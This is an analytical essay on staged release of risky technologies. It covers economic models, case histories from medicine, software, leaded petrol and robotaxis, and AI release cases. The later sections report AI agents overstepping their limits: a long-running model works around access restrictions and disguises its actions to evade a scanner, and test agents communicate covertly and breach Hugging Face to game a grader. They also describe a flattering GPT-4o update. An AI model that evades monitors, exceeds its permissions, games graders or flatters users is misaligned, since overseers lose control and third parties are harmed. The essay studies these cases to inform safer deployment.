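Reversibility matters even more if the technology looks good from the start. If the damage were 400 instead of 550, full use would gain 20 per period on average before anyone learned anything. Releasing a reversible technology to everyone at once would then be worth 100, compared with about 80 for waiting or running a small trial. Releasing an irreversible one at once would be worth only 40, so waiting or running the trial would still be better.

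Gans's case for speed also depends on small releases revealing little. In his model, a release to 1 per cent of users has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the harm. But in the earlier example, a release at 1 per cent of full use, or 1 million uses a day, was almost certain to reveal the fault within ten days. His assumption suits harms that arise only with widespread use, such as large job losses, better than it suits faults in single conversations. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

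### A trial, then a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let the developer choose between full release and a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, she either releases the system or withdraws it. The chance that a trial with n users provides useful information is

(n/κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users at which a trial is certain to provide information, and α is less than 1. If α is one half, a trial with 1 per cent of that number has a 10 per cent chance of providing information, and a trial with 25 per cent has a 50 per cent chance. The first few users therefore provide the most information per person.

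In this model, immediate release is best if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, a trial is always worthwhile, and it should be larger when the information it provides is more valuable or when the expected harm to each additional user is smaller. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if trials had fixed costs, because some systems would then not be worth testing or releasing.

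They treat irreversible release as a case in which the second period carries no weight, so a trial has no value and the only choice is whether to release. This is more extreme than Gans's model, where people cannot reduce their use but can decide not to expand it.

Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a developer who decides alone includes more people in the trial than the regulator would, and sometimes releases a system that the regulator would withdraw, because she bears little of the harm to others and is more optimistic. Making her pay for the damage may not be enough, since she may still expect less of it than the regulator does. In the two-period example, a developer who puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent expects to pay 27.5 and releases the system to gain 100. A regulator who puts the chance at 20 per cent expects damage of 110 and would hold it back.

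A tax could correct for the developer's optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic she was, but the developer has a reason to exaggerate her worries. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator first either allow release or require a trial, and then use the results to decide whether the developer may expand. They judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy is best only if those beliefs are sound, and an overcautious regulator would withhold useful systems.

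### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Wider use (learning by doing) and the passage of time (learning by waiting) may each reveal which it is, and some side effects may become visible only after both. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator does not know how much more. The firm cannot scale the technology back down.

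The firm may also ignore part of the loss if the technology is harmful, or receive an outsized share of the gains if it is beneficial. In either case, it will take risks that society would rather avoid.

In each period, the regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information, then caps the firm at that level. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. The cap is an adaptive speed limit because it restricts how much the firm can expand from one period to the next and changes as the regulator learns more.

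The main theorem is that no other rule in the model, including any tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case. This holds whatever extra information the firm gets and however strong its incentive to take risks.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan achieves. This is because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case no rule could do better than that plan. The proof then shows, with more difficulty, that the speed limit always achieves at least as much as the plan, even if the firm stays below the cap. This holds because a firm inclined to take risks holds back only when the danger is serious enough that society would also want it to.

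In the two-period example, a beneficial technology brings society 100, and a harmful one brings a net loss of 450. If we ignore the value of later information, society would want to stop expanding once the chance of harm exceeded 18 per cent. A firm that bears only a quarter of the loss would continue until the chance reached 47 per cent. So when this firm stops by itself, society has even more reason to want it to stop. Between 18 and 47 per cent, the firm would keep expanding when society would want it to stop, and the cap limits how far it can expand.

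Staying below the cap is valuable because a firm can always expand later but cannot undo an expansion if bad news arrives. If firms could scale back immediately and at no cost, there would be much less reason for a speed limit, although it would still reduce the harm done before anyone discovered the problem.

A second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules offering this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. With any other such rule, a firm might change its behaviour to push her into relaxing it.

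How fast a firm should expand depends on what the regulator believes and how quickly she learns, so the theorems do not give a specific rate. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. A drawback of the guarantee is that a firm with good private evidence that its technology is safe must still wait for the regulator to become convinced.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper that covers only learning by doing, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why a hard cap can work better than a tax. When harms are rare and extreme, a long period without a disaster can keep a firm just optimistic enough to continue, even though society would prefer it to stop. Under many kinds of tax, there is no limit to how bad the result could be, whereas a hard cap stops the firm however optimistic it is. The same problem can arise in the release loop, because each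 stage without an incident makes the next expansion look safer, even if the trials so far could not have revealed the worst failures.

### Using the time for safety research

Delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works in this case, but how much delay is worthwhile depends on how much protection the extra time provides.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a company whose AI models could escape human control. Part of the risk builds up with every month a model is in use. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Slowing down without doing any safety research adds months of use but doesn't make the advances safer, so it increases the total risk.

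In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take 30 at most. Without safety research, the danger from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company must halve it almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both goals.

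Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. This plan meets both goals if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent for full-speed development in the main scenario. However, customers would receive no service for 30 months.

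These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

AI companies can also reduce the risk without slowing development. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, while new models arrive on their original dates. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts lower.

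Better evidence about safety research would reduce how much customers lose from delay. Under Gan's plan with a full year of safety research, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the main scenario assumes, 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent.

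## What has gradual release done for other technologies and for driverless cars?

Economic models can show when a small trial is worth running, but only by assuming how quickly it would reveal a harm. The history of other technologies offers some evidence about how quickly harms appear. Drug companies test medicines in widening stages, a security company once released a software update without staging it, and oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades before the damage became clear. Among AI systems, driverless cars have the best data on harm per unit of use.

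### The case for learning from mistakes

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter opposing the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against harm. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, argued that the steam engine could never have met this demand. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove their faults as they gain experience, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because it means ruling out one imagined danger after another.

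He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to recover from unexpected dangers after they appear. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his later work, illustrates both with medicines. Forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

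Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argued that resilience is usually a better strategy than anticipation. Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise they spend money on the wrong danger and have less left for the right one. Wildavsky advised people to "sample the unknown in small doses", which is close to what advocates of gradual deployment recommend today.

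Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his letter, Wildavsky added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. He thought resilience depended on having several sources of energy, so that one could fail without causing the others to fail.

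Short thought Wildavsky had gone too far in giving anticipation too little credit for making society safer. Wildavsky had reasoned that society keeps getting safer although new hazards keep arriving, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that researchers often discover hazards by careful monitoring, some of which governments had funded to anticipate harm. He also objected that the people an error hurts may not be the people who gain from the trial.

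*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, sets out a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. The harms become evident as people use it more widely, but by then it is part of the economy and hard to control. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, favoured decisions that people can easily reverse or correct, and did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma. He also examined what makes mature technologies inflexible, including their scale and the long lead times for replacing them. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

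Staged release eases the dilemma only if the harm appears while the technology is still small.

### Precautions first, then deliberate learning

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, tried to combine the two strategies. They asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but instead found the elements of a sensible system, though no regulator had applied all of it. In this system, regulators first protect against the worst outcome and err on the side of caution. They then reduce their uncertainty by testing and by monitoring experience, starting with the most important risks. Finally, they tighten or relax the precautions based on what they learn.

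Research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. Regulators banned the most dangerous experiments and set containment requirements for the rest according to their risk. Scientists then tested some of the worst cases under controlled conditions. When the feared effects did not appear, regulators relaxed the rules step by step. Unlike in ordinary trial and error, the researchers investigated the worst outcomes before they expanded the work.

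Morone and Woodhouse say that for trial and error to work well, the effects of errors must be bearable and clear information about them must arrive fairly soon. Pesticides met these conditions better than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that the new sprays were killing their bees, and by the 1890s farming experts were telling orchardists to spray only after the blossom was over. But persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

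Even prompt information can also go unused. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar problem had occurred at the Davis-Besse reactor. Its operators told the nuclear regulator, but the report seems to have got lost among the thousands the agency received each year. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that institutions should prepare to learn from errors before the errors happen. They also noticed that US reactors differed so much that a lesson from one often did not apply to another.

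### Medicines

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of human trials. The first typically involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred and the third between 300 and 3,000. The US Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass the third, so only about one drug in 16 passes all three. Many of the others fail because they do not work, but the trials also stop harmful drugs while few people are taking them.

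Even a small first stage can harm everyone in it if they all start at nearly the same time. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. Monkeys had tolerated far higher doses. All six men suffered organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first injection, they would have harmed one man instead of six. European regulators later advised researchers to wait between dosing one participant and the next at the start of such trials.

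Some harms go undetected in all three phases. A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of almost 12 years, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, were withdrawn, given a new warning of the most serious kind or made the subject of an official safety notice. The first such event typically came about four years after approval. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, so doctors went on prescribing most of the affected drugs with better information about their risks.

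Sample size explains part of this. A trial with 3,000 patients and no case of a side effect cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000. But the painkiller Vioxx did a common kind of harm. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004, five years after approval, when more than 80 million people had taken it. A trial had found that patients who took it for longer than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. Older people often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the pills, and the harm was not obvious even with millions of users. The decisive evidence came from comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

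An AI developer could face the same difficulty. If a chatbot made some lonely users slightly lonelier, the developer couldn't detect it from any single conversation and would need a comparison group.

### An update without stages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

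According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the crash happened because the new file required the security program to examine a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. The program then read memory it should not have and brought down Windows. Similar files had worked since March because none of them used the 21st value. The automatic checker that approved the new file was written on the false assumption that the program would supply all 21.

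CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent the small configuration files to everyone at once. These files help the program recognise new kinds of attack, so a delay leaves customers exposed. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, but computers that had crashed often could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages too.

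Staging would have worked very well here because the failure was immediate, obvious and common. Releasing the file to 1,000 computers first would have revealed the problem within minutes. Installing it on one ordinary Windows computer before release would also have revealed it, so the case supports basic testing as much as gradual release.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Its additive, tetraethyl lead, stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning after handling it at a refinery in New Jersey, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following year.

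A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, as long as the industry followed safety rules. But it warned that wider use or longer experience might reveal slower-developing diseases that its study could not detect, and asked for research to continue. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on the subject.

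The danger to refinery workers thus became clear in the early stages, because they absorbed large doses and fell ill within days, but the harm to the public did not. Lead from exhaust fumes slightly impaired the development of millions of children, and the loss of intelligence was too small to notice in any one child. Morone and Woodhouse report that the evidence on lead took even longer to emerge than the evidence on DDT, which took 25 years. By then, car makers had designed engines around leaded fuel, and refineries had to change their equipment to do without it.

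Correction eventually worked, but it came too late to help people who had already grown up breathing fumes from leaded petrol. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Less lead in food cans also contributed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

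Selling leaded petrol in one city for five years before selling it elsewhere might have made little difference. The committee had roughly the right worry in 1926, but to test it, researchers would have had to follow exposed and unexposed children for years, using measurements that nobody was taking.

### Waymo and Cruise

Developers of driverless cars began with a person at the wheel who could take over. Better software then let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and so better software. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

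Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in a suburban part of Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In their first million miles without a human driver, its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police (Waymo, 2023). Paid rides then rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 a week in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). By June 2026 the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week.

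Its rival Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also expanded in steps, starting in 2022 with night-time rides in the quieter parts of San Francisco. In August 2023, California let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the state's request.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a collision, which is sensible in most minor ones. The company did not make the dragging clear when it first discussed the crash with regulators, and it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. California suspended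 Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Cruise estimated that, before it corrected the fault, its cars would have had a comparable crash once every 10 million to 100 million miles. They had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the small fleet was unlikely to have revealed the fault earlier, but it did limit how many people the fault injured. Cruise's expansion ended largely because of how the company handled the crash. Regulators cannot safely approve the next stage of a release if they cannot trust the developer's reports.

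### Crashes per mile

Waymo now has by far the largest record. Its cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the company would expect of average human drivers. That is 47 fewer crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. EVwire reports 82 per cent reductions both in crashes that set off an airbag and in crashes causing any injury, or 306 and 707 fewer crashes respectively. These counts and percentages imply the following rates.

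| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| Any injury | 3.9 | 0.70 |

Waymo made the comparison itself. It counts every relevant crash, regardless of fault, and compares the total with the number average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the areas where it operates. The human crash rates are for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't cover motorways. Waymo (2025) lets other researchers download its data to reproduce the results. However, Hawkins reported for The Verge that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

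Comparing serious crashes is fairer than comparing small ones, because robotaxi companies have to report even a scrape, while human drivers often don't. Counting all collisions would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are. But the human average includes people who are drunk or texting, so a car that beats it by a modest margin might still be worse than a careful driver. A margin of 82 per cent makes this much less likely.

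The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events. If that count varies only by chance, it is compatible with a true reduction of about 82 to 99 per cent, so the difference between the latest figure and the 92 per cent that Waymo reported after 170 million miles is not evidence of improvement. The latest figure is better evidence that the safety record did not worsen sharply while the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months. Even 220 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million needed to show, from deaths alone, that a car is at least as safe as a human driver.

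Results from new cities take time to become informative. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, over a distance in which average drivers would have had about 1.2. Average drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time, so chance could explain the result. Waymo's lower rate of less severe crashes in Atlanta was already statistically significant.

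### Faults found in service

Cars that perform well on average can still have systematic faults. Several such faults became apparent only in use, and Waymo recalled its fleet to correct them. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update that the company installs itself.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The software misjudged which way the pickup would move, and since both cars ran the same software, the second repeated the first one's mistake. Waymo updated the software in 444 vehicles, but trucks are so rarely towed at that angle that the lack of another such crash is weak evidence that the repair worked. The following May, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole, and the company updated 672 vehicles. Nobody was hurt in either case.

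A longer-lasting fault led Waymo cars into 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The company corrected the software of 1,212 vehicles, and the federal road-safety regulator closed its investigation in July 2025. The fault was visible and did little harm, but two years passed before a fix reached the whole fleet.

Waymo's cars had more trouble with school buses. US drivers must stop when a bus is letting children on or off, but Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past. The city's school district used cameras on its buses to count 19 violations by late November 2025. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

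None of these violations injured a child, so they do not appear in the crash rates. The district's cameras mattered because they recorded dangerous behaviour before it caused an accident. The episode also shows that a developer can understand a fault well enough to announce a repair and still not have fixed it.

### What the successes leave uncertain

Waymo's record alone is a poor test of gradual expansion, because the driverless cars on the road in 2026 belong mainly to the company for which the method worked best. Cruise and Uber also increased their testing in stages, but both failed and no longer add miles to the total. Uber gave up developing its own driverless cars after one of its test vehicles, with a safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

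Gradual release was also not the only safeguard. Waymo used simulation, closed test tracks and human safety drivers before it removed the driver, and California could withdraw its permits. Drug companies run their trials in phases because the law requires evidence before a sale, and independent boards can stop a trial early. Nobody has compared a company that staged its releases with an otherwise similar one that did not. CrowdStrike comes closest, because it staged some kinds of update but not others, but we cannot tell from one accident how much harm the staging had prevented.

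People can also judge success too early. Morone and Woodhouse wrote that damage to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, might turn out somewhat smaller than scientists had first expected. Measurements over Antarctica in 1987 then linked a severe seasonal loss of ozone to the industrial chemicals scientists had suspected. Governments restricted the chemicals in time, but the earlier record had made the danger look smaller than it was.

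In each of these cases, the harm stayed within limits that people could survive. A faulty robotaxi injures those near it, and a dangerous medicine harms those who take it. Leaded petrol reached almost every country, but governments were still able to ban it. Morone and Woodhouse found few established strategies for decisions where errors could be catastrophic and information comes too late or not at all. Their main example was the training of pilots and air traffic controllers, who practise emergencies in simulators because learning from real ones would be too dangerous.

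## What happened when language models and agents were released in stages?

Nobody keeps a count for language models and agents comparable to robotaxi crashes per mile, so the evidence about their release comes from individual cases. The useful details in each case are what the tests before release missed, who found the fault, what harm it caused before then, and what the developer changed afterwards.

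### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had trained four versions of the model but published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

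OpenAI could not learn how people would use the model just by testing it, so it monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. After the first release it saw some discussion of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage. That discussion had declined by mid-May. In May OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions so that researchers could work on detecting such text before the larger models were available. Given equal numbers of human and machine texts, OpenAI's simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest. By November a stronger detector was right about 95 per cent of the time for the largest.

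Outside partners studied the larger models under contract. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories that each version wrote and showed them to readers. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the two larger versions, which was close to the figure for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This gave OpenAI some reason to expect little extra danger from the last release. But a team at the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-2 could write ideologically consistent extremist text after further training on such material, and that an existing detector missed most of it.

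*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums and only a few explicit plans for misuse, from people with little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies in the same way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The delay also gave less protection as time passed, because students at two universities had independently reproduced GPT-2, and one group published its version in August 2019.

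OpenAI had the largest model from the start of this release, so it could study that model before making it public. This mattered for detecting generated text, because detectors trained on text from the small models did worse on text from the large ones. Later releases lack this advantage, because a developer who releases a new generation of models each year has to prepare for the next one using only its predecessors.

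The months without visible misuse of GPT-2 could mean that the model was nearly harmless or that the delay in releasing it gave defenders enough time. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI suggested that year it had been overcautious with GPT-2 because it expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that nobody had based the caution on that expectation, and that the company had released the model in steps and shared the lessons of each. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. GPT-2's release in four sizes fits that description better than many later releases do.

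### The flattering update

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this work had become part of the pre-release checks. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track its progress.

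The experts who tried the update before release noticed a change, but described it as one of tone and style rather than sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test scores and satisfied trial users because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers were aimed too much at pleasing them. Even 100 times as many users would only have made the estimate of their approval more precise.

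Ordinary users made the fault obvious. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), they posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one person reported on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had enough evidence to act. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the effect before the rollback began on Monday. It is unknown how many people had acted on bad advice by then.

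The people in the small trial had used the same model. The main difference after full release was that users described what they disliked in their own words and compared their experiences in public. OpenAI promised, among other changes, an optional early-testing phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. This might reveal such complaints while few people are exposed to the model. The company also added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the evidence rested on judgement and the measurements looked good.

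OpenAI faced a related choice on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers, three weeks after bringing the model to the free version of ChatGPT. In the company's own tests, the updated model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had offered in August. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a test of mental-health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI released the update despite these results. It gave the rates of factual error only in a chart, according to Infobae, and published no comparison of how flattering the two versions were, so outsiders can see some of the update's side effects but cannot measure how well it reduced flattery.

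### An agent that kept trying

Of these cases, OpenAI's 2026 internal trial of a long-running model best supports starting small. Monitoring during the trial revealed that the model tended to work around restrictions. The company's existing tests, designed for models that work for shorter periods, had missed this.

In one incident, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub, after spending an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on its access. Outside entries then used its method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that another company was testing on the same contest.

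In a second incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions and tried again. It stated to the user and in its written reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. The existing controls checked each action separately, but each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. The new monitor therefore reviews whole sequences. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue.

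OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. However, its severity ratings for the failures that the new safeguards missed in the replayed sessions deserve some caution. It gave a low rating to a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but that timed out before running. It also gave a low rating to a case in which the model explored other employees' computing resources without a good reason, though it didn't gain access. These ratings are defensible, since little could have gone wrong beyond those machines, but a reviewer who judged actions by what they could have done might have been stricter.

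The company has kept adjusting the monitor so it interrupts people less often. Each adjustment could also make the monitor miss more, so the weeks without an incident are evidence about an earlier version of the system.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### An intrusion during testing

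The other firm was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

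METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

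Faulty test questions helped set this off. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not find a proper solution began looking for other ways to get a passing score. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but assumed that the grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. So they went to Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat.

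The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

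Hugging Face found the intrusion first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it contained the attack, reported it to the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

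OpenAI had received several warnings:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
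- On 8 July, agents reached the internet by a different route.

OpenAI stopped the test 55 days after the team's observation in May. In the GPT-4o case, it had begun the rollback about three days after full release. The response to GPT-4o was faster partly because millions of people could see the flattery, whereas only a few employees saw the agents' messages and they did not recognise how much the messages mattered. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know the messages were significant.

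Afterwards OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model, restricted network access across its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent more computing power than the work it covers, and that the company also suspended its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards.

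OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after it knew what to look for. The alert in June also shows that an alarm helps only if the person who receives it stops the test.

A staged public release could not have prevented any of this, because the harm came before any release and the main model was never going to be released. OpenAI argues that the public version of its systems would have been safer. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI is right, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use, at least for this kind of failure.

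A developer can still apply gradual exposure to the tests themselves. OpenAI's experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If the company had launched only a few dozen, one might still have escaped, but 700 could not have worked together on the attack. Smaller test runs would have helped only if the company had treated what it saw in them as a reason to stop, and it had already seen many warning signs in May and June.

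### Breaches in other companies' tests

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Releasing those models to the public in stages could not have prevented these breaches either.

Three companies were affected, so one firm's carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A security test has to give a model the tools and encouragement to attack something, and the developer relies on isolation to keep the attack from reaching outsiders. Both the isolation and the people monitoring it can fail, so testing longer before release also carries a risk to outsiders.

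### A release that OpenAI cancelled

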